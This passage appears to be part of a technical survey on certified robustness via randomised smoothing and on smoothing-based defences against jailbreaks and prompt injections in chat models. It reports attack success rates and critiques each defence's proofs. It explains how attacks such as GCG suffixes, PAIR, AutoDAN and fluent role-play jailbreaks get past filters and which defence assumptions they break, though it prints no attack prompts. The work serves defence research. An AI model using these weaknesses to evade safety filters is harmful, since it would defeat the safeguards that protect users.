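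Training on injections also did little to protect against jailbreaks. In OpenAI's test with attackers that adapt over a conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image-based attacks, and call robustness "far from solved".

OpenAI continued the approach with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections, averaged over queries, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but this was against the same kind of automated attacker. The jailbreak tests are more informative about new attacks. In one, Astra had high refusal rates on prompts of which half came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. In another, Astra did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and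 describes as quite different from the ones it trained on.

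## Randomised smoothing: how noise yields a guarantee

Tests of an adversarially trained model cover only the attacks the testers tried. Randomised smoothing can instead prove that no change of a stated kind and size will alter a classifier's answer. The proof needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even for networks too large for other methods of proof.

### The Gaussian certificate

The base model is the ordinary classifier that labels each noisy copy of an input. The smoothed model is built from it and returns the label that the base model is most likely to give under the noise. A vote over the noisy copies estimates that label.

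A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. Most noisy copies of the original are about as likely to come from the altered input, so the vote cannot change much. This is true even if the base model is easy to fool, because the attacker controls the input but not the noise.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how large a change the vote can withstand under Gaussian noise. This noise adds an independent random amount, from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every number in the input. Suppose the base model gives answer A with probability p_A on noisy copies and gives no other answer with a probability above p_B. The smoothed model then returns A for every altered input closer to the original than

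R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

R is the certified radius. It is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 in 99% of cases. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If p_A is 0.90, the radius falls to 0.64. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change each of 1,000 pixels by 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

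To prove the two-class result, take any change of length d. All we know about the base model is that it answers A on noisy copies of the original with probability p_A. The proof finds the worst base model that fits this fact, meaning the one that answers A least often on noisy copies of the altered input. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, shows that this model divides the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. The boundary lies at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the original input. The change moves the input a distance d towards it, so the probability of answer A falls to

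Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

This is above one half as long as d is less than the radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of length 1 could lower the probability from 99% to 63%, but A would still win the vote.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the base model might be the worst one consistent with them. A real network may well resist larger changes than its certificate covers. Lécuyer and colleagues, who first proposed the method as a provable defence, had obtained smaller radii for the same noise.

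More noise allows a larger radius but makes inputs harder for the base model to classify. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With σ at 0.25, the smoothed model classified 67% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ at 1, accuracy fell to 44%, but the model classified 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

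### Training on noisy inputs

The certificate is valid for any base model, but the radius will be small or zero unless the model usually classifies noisy inputs correctly. The noise is far larger than the changes the certificate covers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with σ at 0.5 the noise typically has a length of about 194, compared with a radius of 1.16 in the example. A network trained only on clean photographs may classify such noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues added the same kind of noise to the training images.

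In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, training on random noise gave almost no protection against changes chosen to fool the model. Smoothing uses noise training for a different purpose. It makes the base model accurate on noisy copies, and the vote turns this accuracy into robustness. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that combined smoothing with adversarial training and achieved the largest certified radii of its time.

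Smoothing for text likewise trains base models on texts with random words replaced, hidden or deleted. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa have an advantage when the noise hides words, because they were originally trained to guess hidden words.

### The masking certificate

One could add Gaussian noise to a text's embeddings, but replacing a single word can move them outside the certified radius. Inserting a word shifts every later word by one position, so almost all the embedding values change. A useful certificate for text needs noise that acts on whole words and a distance that counts how many words the attacker has changed.

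*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses masking, which Levine and Feizi had applied to image pixels in 2020. Its method, RanMASK, keeps k words at random from a text of N words and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. The base model then classifies the masked text.

Suppose an attacker has replaced r of the words. If the program happens to mask all of them, the result is identical to a masked copy of the original text, and the base model gives the same answer. The attack can make a difference only in copies that keep at least one changed word. There are C(N, k) ways to choose which k words to keep, and C(N − r, k) of them avoid every changed word. The chance of keeping at least one is therefore

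D = 1 − C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

Let p be the probability that the base model gives answer A on masked copies of the original. In the worst case, the base model had answered A on every copy that keeps one of the attacked positions, and now gives another answer on all of them. The probability of A then falls by D. The answer is therefore safe if

p − D > 1/2.

The table shows the result for a text of 20 words, of which the program keeps four, with p at 0.90.

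| Words changed | D | Lowest possible probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The certificate holds when an attacker changes at most two words, whichever positions they choose and whatever words they put there. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that makes about 475 billion possible texts, and the formula covers them all without running the model on any of them.

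Keeping fewer words makes D smaller. If the program kept only two words and p were still 0.90, the certificate would cover four changes. But few classifiers could be right 90% of the time after seeing two words out of 20.

The certificate also covers changes that should alter the answer. If a smoothed model calls a review positive and is certified against any one-word change, it must still do so after someone changes "good" to "awful". Large radii are therefore possible, and desirable, only when the correct answer depends on many words, which is usually true of a news story's topic but often not of a short sentence's sentiment.

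### Estimating the vote

Computing p exactly is impractical because a 200-word text has more than 10^27 masked versions that keep 20 words. The program instead samples some of them and counts the votes. It then replaces p in the formula with a lower confidence bound, calculated to exceed the true p in at most, say, 5% of sampling runs.

Suppose 90% of the copies in the 20-word example vote for A. With 5,000 sampled copies, the 95% confidence bound is about 0.893. Subtracting 0.37 leaves 0.52, so the certificate still covers two changes. With only 100 copies, the bound is about 0.84, which leaves 0.47 after the same subtraction, so the certificate covers only one change.

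Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the winning answer, then 100,000 fresh ones to calculate the bound. Using the same copies for both would favour whichever answer had appeared too often by chance. They set the confidence level at 99.9%, while text studies generally use 95% or 99%. At 95% confidence, sampling error may produce up to 50 false certificates per 1,000 inputs on average, but a correct certificate holds against every attack in its set.

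Certifying a large radius requires a very large number of samples. Even if the base model gave the same answer everywhere, making the true radius infinite, 1,000 samples would certify a radius of only 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 samples would certify 3.81σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card.

An ordinary prediction from 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds, but it is less reliable than the idealised vote over all possible noise to which the certificate applies. In the masking example, two changes could lower the probability of A to 0.53, and fewer than half of 100 random copies would then vote for A about 23% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' system abstains when the vote is too close. This avoids most wrong answers, but an attacker could still make the system abstain on many inputs.

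### Random synonyms

The type of noise determines which changes a certificate can cover:

| Noise | Changes covered | Changes not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on embeddings | Small movements in embedding space | Most changes of words |
| Random synonyms | Any number of swaps from a fixed synonym list | Words not on the list, insertions and deletions |
| Masking | A limited number of replaced words, including misspelt ones | Insertions and deletions |
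| Deletion | A limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements | Rewrites that need more edits |

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) assumes the attacker may replace every word in the text, but only with synonyms from a known list. It makes each noisy copy by replacing every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words, which includes the word itself.

If the attacker changes "good" to "great", the program draws from the set for "great" instead. The two sets overlap, so many of the possible replacements are the same. Let q_i be the smallest share of word i's set that also appears in the set of one of its synonyms. However many words the attacker changes, the probability of any answer can then change by at most

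Q = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_N.

The leading answer's probability can fall by Q and the runner-up's can rise by Q, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2Q. For a text of 20 words with 99% overlap at each word, Q is 0.18 and the lead must exceed 0.36. For 200 such words, Q is 0.87, and no lead is large enough because a lead cannot exceed 1.

The method can still certify long reviews because many words have an overlap of exactly 100%. The program builds its sets by following chains of synonyms. If a linked group contains no more than 100 words, every word in it gets the same set, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the noise.

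Ye and colleagues tested this on IMDB film reviews, using 5,000 copies of each review and 99% confidence. With that many copies, sampling error adds about 0.05 to the required lead. Certified accuracy, the share of texts that the model classifies correctly with a certificate, was 81.2% for a small convolutional network and 87.4% for BERT. An undefended BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under a synonym attack. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, certified accuracy was 24.9%.

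The size of the sets matters a great deal. These are the results for the small network on IMDB:

| Largest set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

When the replacement sets are small, the model is accurate, but the sets overlap too little to certify many reviews. When they are very large, nearly every correct answer can be certified, but the replacements often destroy the review's meaning.

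*Text-CRS* (2023) refines the noise by choosing close synonyms more often than distant ones. For both methods, the defender must know the attacker's synonym list in advance. Zeng and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since some attacks use a language model to generate substitutes for each text and others misspell words.

### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues' method of carrying ranges through a network layer by layer is called interval bound propagation. It uses no sampling, so its guarantee is certain rather than 95% or 99% sure. However, it needs the model's weights and has to follow every calculation inside the network. Because it represents possible changes as ranges of word embeddings, it does not work for models that read characters or pieces of words, as most modern language models do. The ranges also become too wide to be useful in large networks. Smoothing avoids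 these problems because it uses only the base model's outputs, but it has to run that model thousands of times for each certificate. When Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on small networks, interval bounds certified 79.7% of IMDB reviews and smoothing certified 81.2%. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 14.0% for interval bounds and 24.9% for smoothing. Smoothing's main advantage was that it also worked with BERT.

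### Masking in practice

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with RoBERTa on 1,000 texts each from AG News, a collection of news items to sort by topic, and SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative. The median radius is the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the texts have a certificate.

| Texts | Share of words masked | Accuracy | Median radius |
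|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 word |
| AG News | 70% | 94.5% | 2 words |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 words |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 word |
| SST-2 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 words |
| SST-2 | 90% | 49.6% | None |

With 90% of the words masked, RoBERTa could still identify the topic of most news items. On SST-2, its accuracy fell to chance at the same masking rate, because a sentence's sentiment often depends on one or two words, such as "love", which the mask usually hid.

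These radii are somewhat larger than the strict formula allows. Zeng and colleagues subtract β × D, rather than D, from p, where β is the probability of answer A on those masked copies of the original that keep at least one of the attacked positions. The formula is correct if β is known, but β depends on which words the attacker chooses. They used p to approximate β after finding that the two were very close when the positions were chosen at random.

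An attacker would choose the words that the model relies on most, and β could then be higher than p. In the 20-word example with p at 0.85, if the base model is right on every copy that contains either of two words, changing them could lower the probability to 0.85 − 0.37 = 0.48 and reverse the vote. The approximation gives 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.37 = 0.54, so the answer would wrongly appear safe. For a 44-word news item with four words kept, a certificate for five changes requires p above 0.89 with the strict formula but only above 0.83 with the approximation.

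RanMASK also did well against actual attacks, which may change more words than the certificate covers. Under TextFooler, a synonym attack, its accuracy on AG News was 55.1%, compared with 15.8% for undefended RoBERTa and 24.6% for FreeLB, which trains on perturbed embeddings. Part of this gain may come from vote counting misleading the attack. TextFooler changes one word at a time and checks the model's scores, but the vote count can stay the same while the model becomes less certain. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the base model's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under attack fell to 42.7%.

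*RobustMask* (2025) extends masking to models that rank documents, to stop attackers from moving a document up or down the list by changing a few words.

### Deletion and edit distance

Masking keeps every word in its place, so its certificate does not cover insertions or deletions. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. RS-Del, a method from 2023, certifies a classifier against all three kinds of edit by deleting words at random. The remaining words move together to fill the gaps, so two texts of different lengths can produce the same noisy copy.

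Suppose the program deletes each word with probability 0.9, and the base model then gives answer A with probability p. The effect of a single edit depends on its type:

- If the attacker inserts a word, the program deletes it again 90% of the time, and the copy is then no different from a copy of the original. The probability of A is therefore at least 0.9 × p.
- If the attacker deletes a word, the altered text behaves like the original in those cases where the program deletes that word. The program keeps the word only 10% of the time, so the probability of A is at least (p − 0.1)/0.9.
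- A replacement is a deletion followed by an insertion. Combining the two bounds gives p − 0.1.

If p is 0.90, these lower bounds are 0.81 after an insertion, 0.89 after a deletion and 0.80 after a replacement. For any given number of edits, the bound is lowest when all of them are replacements. After r replacements, it is p − (1 − 0.9^r), so when p is 0.90 the certificate covers any four edits.

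Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than six edits at this deletion rate, because 0.9^7 is less than one half. A higher rate raises the limit but leaves little of a short text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts. If it deletes 97.7% of a 1,000-word email, keeping about 23 words, a unanimous vote could certify up to 29 replacements. An attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate, so the full proof must account for the altered text's length. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of words kept for each range of text lengths.

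Huang and colleagues compared these methods with RanMASK and with deletion at a fixed rate of 90%, using RoBERTa throughout. Each cell shows the accuracy on unaltered texts, then the average certified radius, in which misclassified texts count as zero.

| Texts | No smoothing | RanMASK | Fixed deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 57.2%, 0.61 | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
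| IMDB reviews | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 98.0% | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9%, 4.83 | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

RanMASK's radius counts only replacements, so the same radius is a weaker guarantee. AdaptDel+ more than doubled the radius on emails and news with a small loss of accuracy, but it did no better than the simpler AdaptDel on reviews. Huang and colleagues also report that their certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier ones. That corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly ten million.

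Deletion also takes less computation than masking because the base model processes only the words that remain. With 5,000 copies per email, RanMASK took 13.9 seconds on an A100 chip and AdaptDel+ took 1.9 seconds.

AdaptDel's larger certificates did not make it more resistant to actual attacks. On 200 IMDB reviews, TextFooler reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5% and that of fixed-rate deletion from 88.0% to 53.0%. Both did much better than FreeLB, which fell from 94.0% to 10.0%. Against CLARE, an attack that also inserts and deletes words, FreeLB had the highest accuracy, at 73.5% compared with 66.5% for AdaptDel.

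Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance, like other counts of changed words, is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

### Filtering the noisy copies by meaning

Random masking and deletion leave broken sentences, which makes the base model's task harder. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the copies readable and close to the original in meaning. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then replaces some of these with synonyms, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and counts the votes only in the largest group.

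The experiments used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, as the base model, with 1,000 copies of each text. The table gives the average radius in words. GSM8K is a set of mathematical word problems that each have a single number as the answer, so the model's answers can be combined by voting. Free-text replies seldom match word for word, so smoothing them requires a different way to combine them.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
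|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The improvement is modest. These radii are also better understood as estimates than guarantees. The radii count changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the original and could influence which words the language model keeps. Wang and colleagues also use an approximation like RanMASK's β, and they assume without proof that grouping raises the leading answer's probability.

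CluCERT's use of synonyms also breaks the masking proof. That proof works because a copy that hides every changed word is identical to a copy of the original with the same positions hidden. CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words, so a changed word can still affect the copy through its synonyms. The proof would hold if CluCERT chose replacements using only the visible words.

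## Smoothing defences for chat models

If every distinct reply from a chat model counted as a separate answer, most answers would get only one vote. So someone has to decide which replies count as the same before a program can count the votes.

### Sorting replies into classes

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply randomised smoothing to models that answer questions about images. They pass each reply to an "oracle", a second model that sorts replies into classes. The oracle can label replies as harmful or harmless, match them to a robot's fixed list of commands, or group replies that mean the same thing. The Gaussian certificate then applies to the model and the oracle together.

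The oracle sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it puts a reply in the wrong one of two classes with probability e. If the model gives a harmless reply with probability p, the oracle reports a harmless reply with probability

q = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e,

and therefore p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e). If q is 0.90 and e is 0.05, p is 0.94. Whenever q is above one half and e is below it, p is at least as large as q. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe estimate of p even if nobody knows e. But this holds only if the oracle errs equally often in both directions. An oracle that missed 40% of harmful replies and never misjudged a harmless one would report 55% harmless replies when the true figure was 25%.

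Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open model, by adding noise to an image while asking harmful questions. With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about half the radius with 10,000. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the question. They call the choice of noise for text prompts an open problem.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used random changes to characters. They had noticed that the strings found by GCG are fragile and usually stop working when about a tenth of their characters change. Their defence has four steps:

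1. The program makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, replace scattered ones or replace a continuous run.
2. The chat model answers every copy.
3. A judge decides whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. The program takes a majority vote and returns a random reply from the winning side.

To analyse this, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker has added a suffix to a harmful request and that the suffix is k-unstable. This means that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. The vote then blocks the attack with probability

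Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

A tie counts in the defender's favour, so five safe replies from ten copies are enough. If α is 0.7, the vote succeeds with probability 0.95. If α is 0.3, it succeeds with probability 0.15, so voting makes the defence worse when α is low.

The value of α depends on how many of the random changes land in the suffix. In the attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the characters changes 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight suffix changes are enough to break the attack, one copy defeats it about 78% of the time and a vote of ten copies 99% of the time. These rates fall to about 9% for one copy and less than 0.1% for the vote if breaking the attack takes twelve.

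This is much weaker than a certificate that covers every text within a radius, because it gives only the chance of blocking one particular suffix whose k is already known. An attacker can look for suffixes with a larger k. The formal version of the theorem, reprinted in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), also requires k to be no larger than the number of characters the program changes.

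Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, an early open chat model, and about half the time on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies and random replacements. It also halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although the theorem doesn't cover PAIR's prompts, which are fluent and have no suffix.

With few copies, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than changing fewer, because of how the judge classified replies. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges count this as a jailbreak because it is not a refusal.

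### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check offers a firmer guarantee without random noise or voting. It uses a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter after each removal. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is exactly the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, erase-and-check rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the suffix contains. It therefore catches at least as large a share of attacked prompts as the filter catches of plain requests, which is the theorem in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Developers can measure this guaranteed share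 by running the filter on plain requests. The paper's two filters caught 92% and 99% of them.

The theorem does not cover a longer suffix or a request the attacker has rewritten as a story. Other variants of the method handle tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of checks grows quickly. To cover any three scattered tokens in a 100-token prompt, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions of the prompt.

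More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless text 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a program that checks 21 versions of each prompt will reject 19% of harmless prompts. Real errors are not independent, but *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as d increases. It gives running time as the method's main limitation.

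### Rewriting the prompt

Random character changes make harmless requests harder to understand. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to rewrite each copy of the prompt. The model corrects spelling, changes verbs to the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats the text. The chat model answers each rewritten copy, and a judge assesses the answers before a vote, as in SmoothLLM.

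A small trained network selects the rewrites. It mostly selects summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless requests. A summary can remove the fictional setting that makes a jailbreak work. Correcting the spelling of an ordinary question barely affects it.

Ji and colleagues first tested prompts that had already jailbroken Vicuna without a defence. With semantic smoothing, 20% of PAIR's prompts still worked, as did 26% of those from AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks from hand-written ones. Some of this drop probably comes from testing only prompts that had worked before. PAIR's prompts rarely contain spelling mistakes, yet spelling correction alone cut their success from 100% to 52%, so many might have failed on a second try even without a defence. When the attackers could search against the defended model, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN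 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without a defence.

Rewriting a prompt can also preserve an attack. When Ji and colleagues had a model paraphrase prompts containing GCG's gibberish, it often turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as a request to write the answer as computer code. They then showed people a reply and two such paraphrases, and people picked the paraphrase that matched the reply 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the gibberish therefore seems to have a meaning that a paraphrase can keep.

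Self-denoised smoothing hides random words and has the chat model fill the gaps before it answers. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) introduced it for classification, where the masking certificate still holds because the model fills the gaps using only the visible words.

The method also did well against actual attacks on classifiers. According to *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), it was 19.7% more accurate than the next-best defence on news topics under an attack that misspells words, and lost only 1.2% accuracy on unaltered texts. The paper also tested the method against jailbreaks but reported only measured success rates.

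Only two of these four defences therefore carry a proof for jailbreaks:

| Defence | What the proof covers for jailbreaks | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | The chance of blocking a given suffix | The suffix fails after k known changes |
| Erase-and-check | The share of attacked prompts that it detects | The attack adds at most d tokens to a plain request |
| Semantic smoothing | Nothing | – |
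| Self-denoised smoothing | Nothing (its certificate is for classification) | – |

### Allowing some altered attacks to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks stop working once k characters of the suffix have changed. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and did not drop to zero at any particular point. They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, (k, ε)-unstable, under which an attack still works with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed.

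They proved that each copy then defeats the attack with probability

α ≥ (1 − ε) × (the probability that at least k changes land in the suffix).

The rest of the calculation is the same as for SmoothLLM. In their example, a company accepts an ε of 5%. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, they fitted the success rate after k changes with the curve

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This falls below 5% when k reaches 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100, replacing 10% of the characters makes the attack fail on each copy with a probability of at least 93%. By the formula, a vote of ten copies then blocks the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

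The proof is correct, but the curve does not establish the proof's assumption. The theorem requires a limit on ε for each suffix, while the curve gives an average over many suffixes. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every change and the rest never survive. The average is 5%, but the vote would block only 95% of the attacks, however many copies it used. The curve also comes from particular attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and they note that PAIR would need a larger k than GCG.

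### Training a model to read partly hidden prompts

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, applied masking directly to jailbreaks. Their method, certified semantic smoothing, hides a random selection of the user's tokens but leaves the developer's instructions and the chat template visible. A fine-tuned model uses the remaining tokens to classify the request as one to refuse or answer, and the program takes a vote across different random selections. The fine-tuning, called noise-augmented alignment, trains the model to recognise harmful requests from incomplete text.

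Masking can provide a valid certificate against replaced tokens, but this paper's version contains an error. Let ρ be the probability that a masked copy hides every token the attacker changed. The theorem requires the leading answer to be ahead of the other by more than 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives 2 − 2ρ. The recommended setting keeps 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for one changed token. The printed condition then requires a lead of more than 0.4, while the condition from the proof requires more than 1.4. A lead cannot exceed 1, so the correct condition certifies no changes at this setting.

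Cheng and colleagues used the printed condition to calculate a median radius of eight tokens at this setting. They also report a radius of 28 tokens when the program keeps 10% of the text, where the correct condition allows at most six. With 10% kept, accuracy on MMLU was 34.2%, compared with 67.9% with 70% kept. Like RanMASK's certificate, this one does not cover insertions, such as a suffix that makes the prompt longer.

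The experimental results do not depend on the proof. On Llama 3 8B, the defence reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% and TAP's from 68.9% to 0.8%. These results are evidence that the trained model resists these two attacks, but they do not guarantee that it resists others.

### Disrupting the prompt and then repairing it

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines SmoothLLM with semantic smoothing. The defence first alters random characters or words in the prompt, then has a model rewrite the damaged text so that the chat model receives normal sentences. If the vote favours answering, the defence returns the answer to the original prompt, which helps preserve the quality of the answer.

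They proved that any smoothing defence with N copies blocks an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. For ten copies and a 95% chance of success, α must be at least 0.89. The exact formula for SmoothLLM requires only about 0.70, so the new bound is looser, but it requires no assumption about suffixes.

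The theorem does not show whether α is large for a given attack. Lin and colleagues instead assume that α rises at least in proportion to the amount of disruption, at a rate they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast something can change, so it cannot guarantee a minimum rise. The "guaranteed" in the title therefore depends on a property they have not proved for any attack.

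Their experiments are more persuasive. They compared several defences on Qwen2.5 7B, using saved attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attacker that learns and combines jailbreak strategies. The last column gives the share of harmless instructions that the model followed correctly.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
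| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

Disrupt-and-rectify had the best balance, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on more than a third of requests. When PAIR could search against the defended model, its success rate rose from 10% to 12%.

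### The cost in model calls and quality

SmoothLLM generates and judges an answer for each of N copies of a prompt. Semantic smoothing also needs a model call to rewrite each copy. With ten copies, disrupt-and-rectify took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for an undefended model.

Two copies of the prompt are often enough to stop a fragile attack. A tie counts as a failed attack, so the attack has to work on both copies. SmoothLLM with two copies and random replacements reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 52.0% to 3.1%, and disrupt-and-rectify with two copies took only 1.6 seconds.

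Proving something about the vote takes many more samples than taking the vote. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) that even if all copies agree, it takes at least six to show, by a standard 95% confidence interval, that the true probability of that result is above one half. Ten copies that all agree show only that it is above 69%. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 samples for each certificate, and the full set took about 450 GPU-hours. Running copies in parallel reduces the wait but not the computation. On four A100 chips, Seferis and colleagues certified an image in 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer.

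Quality drops most when a defence damages the text without repairing it. In the comparison on Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both nearly halved the share of harmless instructions that the model followed. Milder noise lowers quality less. When Robey and colleagues changed 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

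### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

Most of these tests used attacks found by automated search. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit that tested the defences on jailbreaks written in ordinary language. They gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including online forums and research datasets, and added some of their own. The prompts used methods such as role-play, hypothetical scenarios and persuasive rephrasing. The researchers ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

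Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what would happen if fluent prompts broke that assumption. For example, changing a few characters does not alter the meaning of a role-play scenario, so they predicted that SmoothLLM would have little effect. They used ten copies for SmoothLLM and seven each for semantic smoothing and self-denoising. A safety classifier judged the replies, and people checked some of its decisions. These are the attack success rates:

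| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoising | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% |

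No defence gave consistent protection. But four of the six models refused every prompt even with no defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite could improve. By a simple test of proportions, the mean for each of the four defences does not differ reliably from the mean with no defence.

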